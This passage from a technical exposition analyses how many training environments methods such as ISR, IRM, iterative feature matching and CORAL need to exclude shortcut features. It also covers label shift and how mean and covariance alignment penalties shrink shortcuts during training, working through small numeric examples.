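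The vectors $m_e-\bar m$ add up to zero, so $E$ of them span at most $E-1$ dimensions. The condition on $M$ requires them to cover all $q$ shortcut directions, which takes at least $q+1$ environments.

In the example, the class mean moves by (−2, 0, 2) from environment 1 to environment 2 and by (0, 2, 2) from environment 1 to environment 3. The only direction perpendicular to both is (1, −1, 1), which gives $z_1-z_2+z_3=u$. Without environment 3, (0, 1, 0) would also qualify. It selects $z_2$, which consists entirely of shortcuts but has a class mean of 2 in both environments. A third environment with shortcut means (1, 1) would not rule it out, since the mean of $z_2$ would still be 2. If the shortcut means all lie on one line, the class mean moves along only one direction, even with a hundred environments.

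More classes can compensate for fewer environments. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) compare the means of all $k$ classes. Each class contributes up to $E-1$ directions, so $\lceil q/k\rceil+1$ environments can be enough. With 100 shortcuts and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The two-class model needs $q+1$ because it assumes that the class means are mirror images, so the negative class adds no new direction. Wang and colleagues point out that this symmetry is unnecessary and that without it two classes need only $\lceil q/2\rceil+1$ environments.

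### Finding the shortcuts from class covariances

ISR-Cov, the other algorithm of Wang and colleagues (2022), ignores the means. In the positive class, the covariance of the representation is

$$C_e=\sigma^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top,$$

and subtracting the covariances of two environments again cancels the stable part:

$$C_2-C_1=(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)\,BB^\top.$$

If the two shortcut variances differ, this matrix has exactly $r$ eigenvalues equal to zero, and their eigenvectors are the directions with $B^\top p=0$. The algorithm sorts eigenvalues by absolute value, because the difference may be negative, and keeps the $r$ smallest. It then projects the data and trains the head as ISR-Mean does. For environments 1 and 2 of the example,

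$$C_2-C_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&3&0\\3&6&3\\0&3&3\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 9. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1, 1), so two environments now suffice to recover $u$. They would also suffice with a thousand shortcuts. No algorithm can manage with one environment, where nothing distinguishes a shortcut from a stable feature.

ISR-Cov fails on environments 1 and 3. Their shortcut variances are both 1, so $C_3-C_1$ is zero and ISR-Cov cannot distinguish stable features from shortcuts, however different the means are. If shortcuts differ between environments only in their means, the developer needs ISR-Mean, which requires more environments.

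The count of two also relies on the model's assumption that a single number, $\sigma_e^2$, sets the variance of every shortcut, so any change in it reveals all of them. If only $v_1$ became more variable, the covariance difference would have a single nonzero eigenvalue and $v_2$ would go undetected. ISR-Cov can also mistake a stable feature for a shortcut if one hospital's measurements of it are noisier, because the noise changes its covariance. The model rules this out by fixing the whole class-conditional distribution of the stable features, which is a stronger assumption than a constant relation to the label.

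### Why IRM also needs many environments

IRM's requirement that one head be optimal in every environment does not always exclude shortcuts. A combination of shortcuts $p^\top v$ has class mean $\pm p^\top m_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2\lVert p\rVert^2$, so its best weight is $2p^\top m_e/(\sigma_e^2\lVert p\rVert^2)$. This weight is the same everywhere if, for some constant $c$,

$$p^\top m_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{for } e=1,\dots,E.$$

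That is one linear equation per environment in $q$ unknowns. If the shortcut means are linearly independent and $E\le q$, a solution exists for any $c$, and the resulting shortcut satisfies IRM's requirement.

With environments 1 and 2 of the example, the solution is $v_1+4v_2$. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 17 in environment 1, and they are 8 and 68 in environment 2. The ratio of mean to variance is the same, so one weight is optimal in both. A head that uses this shortcut together with $u$ is right 86.7% of the time in environment 1 and 91.8% in environment 2, while $u$ alone gives 84.1%. IRM minimizes the training loss among all representations that meet its requirement, so it selects the one with the shortcut. If the means of the shortcut features in environment 2 then change sign, accuracy there falls from 91.8% to 51.7%. Adding environment 3 to the training data excludes this solution,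 because the equation would require a variance of 5 there, but the actual variance is 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, in the linear model, the best predictor based on stable features is the global optimum of IRM if and only if $E>q$, except for degenerate choices of means and variances. When $E \le q$, some predictor that uses shortcuts also meets IRM's requirement and has a lower training loss. It may even use shortcuts alone and still make fewer errors than the stable predictor in environments where the shortcuts are strong enough.

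Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) remark in *Iterative Feature Matching* that IRM "only tries to match the first moment". This moment is the average label given the features, not the mean of the features. IRM accepts $v_1+4v_2$ even though its mean quadruples between environments 1 and 2, whereas aligning either the mean or the covariance within each class would reject it. IRM and class-mean alignment still need the same number of environments, since each leaves $q+1-E$ shortcut directions available when $E\le q$.

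### Matching covariances in rounds

Chen and colleagues replace the single shortcut variance with a full covariance matrix for each environment:

$$S_e=\bar S_e+G_eG_e^\top.$$

The matrix $\bar S_e$ can be any matrix of bounded size, including the worst case for the algorithm. The entries of $G_e$ are independent standard normals. This randomness prevents the shortcut covariances from being chosen to coincide.

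Under this assumption, requiring covariances to match is a weaker test than subtracting them. Suppose two independent shortcuts have variances 1 and 4 in one environment, and 4 and 1 in another. Their sum has variance 5 in both environments, so a representation that uses only the sum would pass the matching test. The difference between the two covariance matrices has diagonal entries 3 and −3 and no zero eigenvalue, so subtraction would reveal both shortcuts. Alignment penalties such as CORAL only require covariances to match, so they need more than two environments to exclude every shortcut.

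A projection from $d$ features to $r$ has $rd$ free entries, and each environment supplies about $r^2$ equations. So, by a rough count, it takes more than $d/r$ environments to find the stable features by matching all the environments at once. With 10 stable features and 990 shortcuts, that is more than 100 environments.

Iterative feature matching reduces this number by proceeding in rounds:

1. Divide the training environments into disjoint groups.
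2. Using the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular, unit-length directions along which the class covariances match, and project the data onto them.
3. Repeat on the projected data with the next group, until only $r$ dimensions remain.
4. Train a linear head on the result.

Keeping the largest possible set ensures that no stable direction is discarded, because stable directions always match. The unit-length condition prevents a shortcut from passing the test just because the projection shrinks it.

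The first round can leave some shortcuts for later rounds to remove. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at most about $q/E_1$ shortcut dimensions remain after matching across $E_1$ environments, up to logarithmic factors. A modest number of environments can therefore halve the number of shortcuts, and nine halvings reduce 990 shortcuts to about two, which three more environments remove.

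The groups have to be disjoint because each projection depends on the environments that produced it. Those environments' covariances already match after the projection, so reusing them would add no constraint. The random matrices $G_e$ of a new group are independent of the earlier projections, so the same probability argument applies in every round.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm finishes in a number of rounds proportional to $\log q$ and recovers the stable predictor, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $q$. Chen and colleagues describe the total number of environments as logarithmic in $q$, but their supporting lemma requires on the order of $\log q$ environments in each round, so the total is closer to $(\log q)^2$. That is still far below $q$ when there are many shortcuts, but the constants are unspecified, so a developer cannot use the theorem to determine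 whether five hospitals are enough.

The random covariances do not help ERM or IRM. With $q$ or fewer environments and linearly independent shortcut means, IRM's requirement becomes $p^\top S_ep=p^\top m_e$, which describes an ellipsoid through the origin for each environment. Chen and colleagues show that these ellipsoids always share a second point, which is a pure shortcut that satisfies IRM's requirement. For ERM, they show that high training accuracy can be a warning sign. If the stable means have length 0.2 and the smallest standard deviation is 1, the stable features alone give an accuracy of 57.9%. Any linear classifier that reaches 65.5% in every training environment is then wrong at least half the time once the shortcut means change sign.

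| Method | What it compares across environments | Environments needed for $q$ shortcuts | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | Means of one class | $q+1$ | Shortcut means, in all $q$ directions |
| ISR-Mean extended to $k$ classes | Means of every class | $\lceil q/k\rceil+1$ | Shortcut means, across classes and environments |
| ISR-Cov | Covariances of one class, by subtraction | 2 | The common shortcut variance |
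| Iterative feature matching | Class covariances, by matching | Order of $\log q$, up to further logarithmic factors | Shortcut covariances, at random |
| IRM | The optimal head | $q+1$ | Shortcut means and variances |
| ERM | Nothing | Can fail with $q$ or fewer | – |

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs fewer environments than iterative feature matching under the same data model. It subtracts two class covariances, much like ISR-Cov, and they prove that two environments are enough. They call it "extremely brittle" because it relies so heavily on the data model, whereas matching also works as a training objective for neural networks. Their theorem on iterative feature matching supports methods like CORAL only indirectly, because CORAL usually matches all environments at one layer, trains the head at the same time and does not constrain the length of the directions. Their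 pseudocode also matches uncentred second moments within each class, while the proof uses covariances.

### Two environments in regression

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, obtain a similar count for regression, where the target $y$ is a number and the goal is to find the coefficients $\beta$ of its direct causes among the inputs $x$. Suppose that the average of $x(y-\beta^\top x)$, the product of the inputs and the prediction error, is the same in both environments. Subtracting one environment's average from the other's gives

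$$G_\Delta\,\beta=Z_\Delta,$$

where $G_\Delta$ is the difference in the average of $xx^\top$ and $Z_\Delta$ the difference in the average of $xy$. If $G_\Delta$ is invertible, two environments determine all the coefficients, however many inputs there are. A method that only equates the average prediction errors gets a single equation from the same two environments. In an example with two inputs, Berarducci and colleagues show that this one equation does not recover the causal coefficients (1, 0), whereas the second-moment method approaches them.

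These are uncentred moments, so differences in means also contribute to $G_\Delta$. Those differences alone could not make $G_\Delta$ invertible with more than two inputs, because they add at most two independent directions. The result also assumes that the environments do not change how the causes affect the target. In another example, where the second environment shifts the target directly and a hidden variable affects both the target and one of its causes, the method gives (0.44, −0.92) instead of (1, 0). It assigns a large weight to an input that is an effect of the target. Such a predictor can still be robust to shifts like those in training, but it does not identify the causes.

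### How much depends on the assumptions

The counts assume that the means and covariances are known exactly, as they would be with infinitely many examples per environment. With real data, sampling error keeps the eigenvalues for stable features from being exactly zero, so these features can be hard to distinguish from a shortcut whose variance changes little. For example, if a shortcut has variance 1 in one environment and 1.05 in another, the true difference is 0.05, but an estimate of that difference from 1,000 examples per environment has a standard error of about 0.06. Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend running ISR-Cov on many pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces.

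Small samples cause a further problem in high dimensions. With 1,024 features, as in the tumour-grading example, and 300 examples of a class in each of two environments, the difference between the two estimated covariances has rank at most 598. At least 426 of its eigenvalues are therefore zero because there are too few examples, and ISR-Cov would select the corresponding directions as stable.

IRM also has trouble with finite samples. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that its practical linear form can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalize worse than ERM, and that sampling noise makes these failures worse. In regression, Berarducci and colleagues tested their method on single-cell gene data with 417 unseen interventions. Ordinary least squares had lower error than their method on about 75% of the interventions when training used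 all 12,605 cells, but on only 23% when training used 100 cells per environment. Most differences were small. More data thus improved the moment estimates but didn't make the second-moment correction more useful, because the uncorrected predictor improved too.

The algorithms also take $r$, the number of stable dimensions, as given. A developer could find $r$ by counting the zero eigenvalues if the moments were exact, but with estimated moments they have to decide which eigenvalues are small enough to count as zero. Setting $r$ to 2 in the ISR-Cov example would also keep the eigenvector (1, 0, −1), which gives $u+v_1-v_2$, a feature that includes both shortcuts. Setting $r$ too low discards useful stable features.

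Linear mixing is the hardest assumption to defend for raw images or text, so Wang and colleagues apply their algorithms to the hidden features of trained networks, although those features are not guaranteed to be linear mixtures of stable and shortcut parts. For nonlinear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that contains only stable features inside balls around the training class means and adds the shortcuts everywhere else. With 100 shortcuts of variance 1, balls of radius 14.1 contain all but about four in a million training examples. The representation therefore looks almost perfectly invariant during training, and IRM's penalty is close to zero. In a new environment whose shortcut means are far from all the earlier ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the shortcuts' relationship to the label also reverses strongly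 enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

Mean and covariance penalties cannot rule out this representation either, because its moments are almost identical across the training environments. The construction proves that such a solution exists but does not show that gradient descent would find it. Whether a deep network avoids it depends on how the network extrapolates beyond its training data, which the moments of the training environments do not measure.

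## Theory: when the class proportions differ

ISR and iterative feature matching compare moments within one class, so they need labels in every environment. Aligning to an unlabelled target requires moments pooled across classes, which depend on how common each class is. A referral hospital that sees more high-grade tumours than a local clinic will have a different average representation even if both stain and scan tissue identically. In this situation, called label shift, each class looks the same everywhere and only the proportions differ, so the features need no correction and aligning them does harm.

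### How class proportions enter the pooled moments

Let $\pi_{e,y}$ be the share of class $y$ in environment $e$, and let $\mu_{e,y}$ and $C_{e,y}$ be the mean and covariance of that class. The pooled moments are

$$\mu_e=\sum_y \pi_{e,y}\,\mu_{e,y},\qquad C_e=\underbrace{\sum_y \pi_{e,y}\,C_{e,y}}_{\text{within classes}}+\underbrace{\sum_y \pi_{e,y}(\mu_{e,y}-\mu_e)(\mu_{e,y}-\mu_e)^\top}_{\text{between classes}}.$$

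Suppose there are two classes with the same covariance, their means differ by a vector $d$, and the positive class has share $\pi_s$ in the source and $\pi_t$ in the target. Under label shift,

$$\mu_t-\mu_s=(\pi_t-\pi_s)\,d,\qquad C_t-C_s=\big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t)-\pi_s(1-\pi_s)\big]\,dd^\top.$$

The differences in mean and covariance both lie along $d$, the direction that separates the class means. If each class keeps the same distribution in both environments, the mean penalty can reach zero only when the class means coincide. The same is true of the covariance penalty, unless the class proportions are swapped between environments, such as 90/10 and 10/90, in which case it is already zero.

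Class proportions also affect correlations. If two features each have class means of ±1, and within each class they are uncorrelated with variance 1, their pooled correlation is 0.5 when the classes are balanced and 0.26 when the split is 90/10.

### An example with one feature

The earlier example has a single feature with class means +1 and −1 and variance 1 within each class. Suppose 50% of the source and 90% of the target are positive. The source then has a pooled mean of 0 and a pooled variance of 2, while the target has a pooled mean of 0.8 and a pooled variance of 1.36. A head trained on the source puts its threshold at 0 and is right 84.1% of the time in both environments.

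| Correction of the target | Mean of positive class | Mean of negative class | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 84.1% |
| Centring | 0.2 | −1.8 | 61.8% |
| Centring, then rescaling the variance to 2 | 0.24 | −2.18 | 61.8% |
| Rescaling around the target's own mean | 1.04 | −1.38 | 81.2% |

Centring moves the positive class so close to the threshold that only 57.9% of it stays on the correct side. Rescaling afterwards cannot help because it changes no signs. Aligning the variance alone lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so most of the loss here comes from aligning the mean. Moving the source to the target and retraining the head gives the same 61.8% accuracy, since the new threshold falls at 0.8. The best rule for the target keeps the feature unchanged and lowers the threshold to −1.10, which gives 93.0% accuracy.

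*SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) reports this over-correction in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The task was to assign each 30 seconds of sleep to one of five stages, and people differ in how much time they spend in each. The network turns each recording segment into a covariance matrix, and a standard correction whitens each person's matrices by their average. This aligns the covariance of the filtered signals, which in turn aligns the mean of the features that the classifier receives. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model of EEG data, the correction removes differences in how brain signals mix at the electrodes if class proportions are equal. If they are not, the corrected features still depend on each person's proportions.

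The correction lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each stage, from 66.3% to 64.9% among 394 patients, but raised it from 68.3% to 70.1% among 32 healthy people. Real environments can differ in both measurement and class proportions, so alignment can have a positive or negative net effect.

### A lower bound on the error

Matching whole distributions does not solve the problem. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit for any classifier with two classes that applies one head to a shared representation. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Write $Y$ for the true labels, $\hat Y$ for the predictions and $\varepsilon$ for the error rate. The argument has three steps:

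1. Applying the same head to both environments cannot increase the distance between them, so $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_s,\hat Y_t)\le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(z_s,z_t)$.
2. Within an environment, the distribution of predictions is close to that of the labels if the error is small: $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y,\hat Y)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
3. By the triangle inequality, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_s,Y_t)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_s}+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(z_s,z_t)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_t}$.

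If the labels differ more between environments than the representations do, it follows that

$$\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_t\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_s,Y_t)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(z_s,z_t)\big)^2.$$

For proportions of 50/50 and 90/10, a perfectly aligned representation therefore has a combined error of at least 7.3%. Counting the positive predictions gives a stronger limit. With identical representations, the head predicts "positive" equally often in both environments, but the true shares differ by 40 percentage points, so the two errors must add up to at least 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) covers the case with no source error, where the target error is at least 40% for these proportions.

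Matching only the mean and covariance is a weaker constraint than matching the whole distribution, and it can leave the classes separable even when their proportions differ. Suppose a one-dimensional representation puts the positive class at +1 and the negative class at −1 in a balanced source, and at +1/3 and −3 in a target that is 90% positive. Both environments have mean 0 and variance 1, and a threshold at 0 makes no errors in either. But a moment penalty does not favour this solution over one that matches the same moments and mixes the classes.

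Zhao and colleagues also trained an adversarial alignment method, which makes environments hard for a second network to tell apart. They used collections of digits with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target peaked within ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the bound, but the collections also differ in appearance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of class proportions.

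### Equal pooled moments with the classes swapped

Pooled alignment can also fail when the class proportions are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source is uniform between −1 and 0 and the target between 1 and 2. The positive class occupies the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a rule that accepts values between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both. Shifting both environments onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them completely but places opposite classes on top of each other. Every classifier's two error rates then add up to 100%, even though the lower bound is 0 because the class proportions agree.

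*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar failure from a shortcut. Maximal coding rate reduction is a training objective that encourages each class to occupy its own compact set of directions. In the construction, two classes are equally common, and a shortcut, such as an image's background, has two values. The network maps one value to the vector (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). The shortcut agrees with the label 99% of the time in the source and 1% of the time in the target.

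Half of the representations are at each vector in both environments, so the pooled distributions and all their moments are identical. But the mean of the positive class moves from (0.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 0.01), and the mean of the negative class moves the other way. The source head's error rises from 1% to 99%, while the value of the coding objective stays the same. The covariance within each class also stays the same, so class-conditional covariance alignment would not detect the reversal unless it also compared class means.

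A perfectly stable feature was also available in this construction, and if the shortcut has any noise, the stable feature scores slightly better on the training objective. Zhou and colleagues therefore show that a nearly optimal representation can fail, without showing that training would produce it. They also prove that the failure cannot occur if class proportions are the same across environments and the distribution of each class changes little. With the same proportions, if the distribution of each class $y$ changes by at most $\rho_y$ in total variation (half the area between the densities), the error of any fixed head changes by at most $\sum_y\pi_y\rho_y$. In the example, this limit is 98 percentage points, which equals the actual change in error.

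### Aligning each class separately

Class-conditional alignment compares the moments of each class and adds up the differences. If every class has the same distribution of representations in both environments, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class, whatever the class proportions (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*). In the one-feature example this bound is 31.7%, which equals the actual total without any correction.

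The guarantee concerns whole distributions, so matching each class's mean and covariance is enough only in special cases, such as when the classes are Gaussian. A network that maps every input to one point also satisfies this per-class matching, as it does the pooled penalties, but its worst-class error is 100%.

This remedy needs labels from both environments, which the training environments in domain generalization have. Chen and colleagues describe stable class-conditional distributions as the assumption behind CORAL and similar methods. Per-class moments are harder to estimate than pooled ones because each class has fewer examples. A class that makes up 10% of 1,000 examples has only 100 for estimating its covariance matrix.

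### Reweighting the source

If the target has no labels, a developer can estimate its class proportions and give each source example of class $y$ the weight $w_y=\pi_{t,y}/\pi_{s,y}$. Under label shift, the weighted source has the same moments as the target. *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) uses this identity to express target moments in terms of source data.

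Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights from the head's mistakes. In the one-feature example, the head calls 84.1% of positives and 15.9% of negatives "positive", and it calls 77.3% of the target "positive". The target's positive share $p$ must therefore satisfy

$$0.841\,p+0.159\,(1-p)=0.773,$$

which gives $p=0.9$ and weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The weighted source has mean 0.8 and variance 1.36, so alignment has nothing left to change.

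They tested this on image collections after removing 70% of the source examples in half of the classes. On VisDA, which transfers from synthetic to real images, adversarial alignment reached 52.9% without weights, 60.2% with estimated weights and 62.1% with the true weights. For a method based on MMD, weighting added 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the collection. These figures are the best test accuracies during training, which a developer could not identify without target labels.

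The estimate of the class proportions depends on each class looking the same in both environments, which alignment is supposed to achieve. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) handles this circularity by alternating between estimating the proportions and aligning the representations. Its estimate comes from matching means and is consistent only if the class-conditional distributions already agree.

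The one-feature example shows why the circularity matters. A scanner that adds 0.8 to every value in a balanced target produces the same pooled mean as a 90/10 split. These two cases differ in variance, which stays at 2 for the scanner and falls to 1.36 for the split. But a 10/90 split with an offset of 1.6 has the same mean (0.8) and variance (1.36) as the 90/10 split. So even when the class distributions are known up to a shift, the first two moments fit two explanations that call for opposite corrections.

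Wu and colleagues avoid estimating exact class proportions. They require only that the target's density be at most a chosen multiple of the source's. If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, that multiple must be at least 1.8 for a perfect classifier to be possible. Training is still not guaranteed to find one, and a larger multiple weakens the constraint.

### Using predicted labels

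In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 source-target pairs covering images, text and tables. They varied the target's class proportions while keeping each dataset's natural differences in appearance. Under the most severe shifts, the methods, except for one based on self-training, typically did worse than a model with no adaptation. Those that did worse included batch-norm adaptation, which standardizes each feature with the target's mean and variance instead of those stored in the network's normalization layers.

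Their remedy first balances the classes, using true labels in the source and the model's own predictions (pseudo-labels) in the target. After training, it adjusts the head's outputs to the estimated target proportions. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts in class proportions, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions stayed the same.

Pseudo-labels contain the head's errors, so balancing the target with them is only approximate. In the one-feature example, balancing by predicted label lowers the target's mean from 0.8 to 0.23. Centring on 0.23 gives 79.0% accuracy, up from 61.8% when centring on 0.8 but still below the 84.1% without centring. Garg and colleagues also found that adjusting the outputs made batch-norm adaptation slightly worse on images when class proportions barely changed. For text, adjusting the outputs without any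 adaptation worked best overall.

Li and colleagues instead learn one extra matrix per person that can undo part of the centring. They choose it so that each prediction is confident while the predictions together cover all the sleep stages. Accuracy for patients rose from 64.9% to 69.9%. The same objective can move noisy recordings in the wrong direction. When it was used to adjust all the network's weights, accuracy was 27 points lower than when it was used to adjust only the matrix.

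### When to condition on the label

Whether to compare environments within classes also depends on the causal structure of the data. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study predictors whose output should not change when an irrelevant attribute of the input changes. They derive the statistical independence that such a predictor must satisfy.

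If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of the attribute within each class. For example, a reviewer's star rating for a film shapes the text of the review, and the film's genre should not affect the predicted rating. If horror films in the sample have higher ratings, accurate predictions will differ between genres on average, and a penalty on that difference would penalize accurate predictions. The distribution of predictions should instead be the same across genres among reviews with the same star rating.

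If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the attribute to the label, predictions must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. Suppose readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and book reviews are both more positive and more likely to receive votes. Among reviews with many votes, those of other products tend to be better written, because they were less likely to get votes otherwise. Conditioning on votes therefore links sentiment to writing quality, so a class-conditional penalty would discourage a predictor from correctly using writing quality. If sample selection instead links the attribute to the label, and the attribute adds no real information about the label, the class-conditional version is again the right one.

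Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by applying MMD to BERT's predictions. One task was to recognize clothing products from their reviews, where the product shapes the text. The pooled penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the class-conditional penalty made them less sensitive. On sentence pairs that people wrote to fit a given label, the class-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but the pooled penalty did no better than ordinary training.

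These independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the attribute in the theorem is not an environment. However, Veitch and colleagues show that the class-conditional criterion also applies to environments when the label causes the input and the environments differ only in a common cause of the label and the attribute. Their guarantee for new environments assumes that the class proportions do not change.

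Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, apply the class-conditional criterion to clinical notes from several sources, where a model can learn to recognize the source and predict the label common there. In their comparison of 19 training methods, including CORAL, resampling the training data to make source and label uncorrelated remained a strong baseline. Resampling has to discard or repeat examples, but it removes the conflict between within-class and pooled alignment, because features that match within every class also match when pooled if class proportions are the same in every source.

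## Theory: how the two penalties act during training

A network can lower an alignment penalty by making its features agree across environments or by making them smaller. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 multiplies differences in mean by 0.1 and differences in covariance by 0.01, and the penalties square these differences. For hospitals A and B in the first example, the mean penalty falls from 10 to 0.1 and the Deep CORAL loss from 2.7 to 0.00027. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) works out how this affects a shortcut. Its method comes from the physics of phase transitions, but the argument can be made using only a function of two weights.

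### Second and fourth powers

Suppose the network multiplies a single input feature $x$ by a weight $g$, the gate, to get the representation $z=gx$. The head multiplies $z$ by a weight $w$, so the prediction is $gwx$. The product $\beta=gw$, the feature's loading, measures how strongly the prediction depends on $x$.

If the mean of $x$ differs by $D$ between two environments and its variance by $V$, the mean of $z$ differs by $gD$ and its variance by $g^2V$. The squared penalties are therefore

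$$D^2g^2\quad\text{(mean)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^2g^4\quad\text{(covariance)}.$$

Gradient descent follows the slopes of the penalties, which are $2D^2g$ for the mean and $4V^2g^3$ for the covariance. With $D=V=1$, lowering the gate from 1 to 0.1 reduces the slope of the mean penalty from 2 to 0.2 and the slope of the covariance penalty from 4 to 0.004. The covariance penalty therefore acts strongly on a prominent shortcut but has almost no effect on a faint one.

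Whether a faint shortcut disappears depends on the other terms in the training loss. When the weights $g$ and $w$ are both small, using the shortcut lowers the prediction error by an amount proportional to $gw$. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, adds a term proportional to $g^2+w^2$. Both are second-power terms, as is the mean penalty, so the mean penalty remains comparable to them however small the weights become. A fourth-power penalty becomes negligible by comparison as the weights shrink.

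The mean penalty can also miss differences between environments. If the environment means already agree, $D$ is zero and the penalty has zero gradient at every gate value. This happens in the earlier example, where two features have correlation 0.8 in one environment and −0.8 in the other. With gates $g_1$ and $g_2$, the covariance between the features differs by $1.6\,g_1g_2$ across the environments, so the squared Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices is $5.12\,g_1^2g_2^2$. Only the covariance penalty acts here, and halving both gates cuts it to a sixteenth.

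### How much of the shortcut remains

For squared error with weight decay, Wang and colleagues study the objective

$$L_0-a\beta+\tfrac12(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta^2+\tfrac12(\kappa+\lambda_2\gamma)g^2+\tfrac12\kappa w^2,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without the feature. The other symbols are:

- $a$, the task signal: the average of $xy$, which measures how well the feature predicts the label $y$.
- $m$, the task curvature: the average of $x^2$, which determines how quickly a large loading starts to overshoot.
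- $\kappa$, the strength of weight decay.
- $\gamma$, the environmental sensitivity: how much the feature differs between environments. For a mean penalty between two environments, $\gamma=2D^2$.
- $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$, the strengths of a second-power and a fourth-power penalty.

At the end of training the slopes with respect to $g$ and $w$ are both zero:

$$(\kappa+\lambda_2\gamma)\,g=w\,[a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta],\qquad \kappa w=g\,[a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta].$$

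Multiplying the two equations and cancelling $gw$ gives $[a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta]^2=\kappa(\kappa+\lambda_2\gamma)$. The loading is therefore

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\kappa(\kappa+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The second-power penalty lowers the numerator, which reaches zero at the finite strength

$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\kappa-\kappa}{\gamma}.$$

The fourth-power penalty only raises the denominator, so the loading shrinks but never reaches zero.

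With a task signal of 0.5, weight decay of 0.1, and task curvature and environmental sensitivity both equal to 1, the loading without a penalty is (0.5 − 0.1)/1 = 0.4. A second-power penalty of strength 2.4 makes the square root $\sqrt{0.1\times2.5}=0.5$, equal to the task signal, which removes the feature entirely. A fourth-power penalty of the same strength leaves a loading of 0.4/3.4, or about 0.12.

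That last figure is exact for a penalty on the squared loading, $(gw)^2$, but a covariance penalty acts on $g^4$ and ignores the head. Replacing the fourth-power term with $\tfrac12\lambda g^4$ and solving the same two equations gives a weaker effect:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Mean penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda g^2$ | Penalty on the loading, $\tfrac12\lambda(gw)^2$ | Covariance penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda g^4$ |
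|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 240 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The DomainBed version of CORAL has the same removal threshold as the mean penalty alone. The covariance penalty only lowers the loading at penalty strengths below that threshold.

Removal can also be slow when the penalty strength is just above the threshold, because the forces on a faint shortcut nearly cancel. With a step size of 0.03, gradient descent needs about 1,500 steps to shrink a small remaining shortcut to a tenth of its size at a penalty strength of 5, and about 20,700 steps at 2.5. A short training run can therefore leave a shortcut in place even when the penalty is strong enough to remove it eventually.

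### Why removal needs weight decay

The threshold depends heavily on the weight decay $\kappa$. Lowering $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the threshold from 2.4 to 250. At the lower value, a mean penalty of strength 2.4 reduces the loading only from 0.499 to 0.451, because training shrinks the gate and offsets this with a head weight 49 times as large. The representation means move closer together, but the prediction still depends on the shortcut almost as much as before. Without weight decay, no finite penalty strength removes the feature.

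The covariance penalty can also be reduced by shrinking the feature weight and enlarging the head weight, which leaves a loading of 0.487 in this case. A penalty on the loading itself prevents this, because rescaling the two weights in opposite directions leaves their product unchanged. It reduces the loading to 0.147. Iterative feature matching prevents the rescaling with its unit-length condition. With the usual penalties, a small moment difference after training is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, unless one also checks the head.

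### When the stable features survive

Each feature has its own threshold. Wang and colleagues call the range between them a selective-retention window:

$$\lambda_c^{\text{shortcut}}<\lambda_2<\lambda_c^{\text{stable}}.$$

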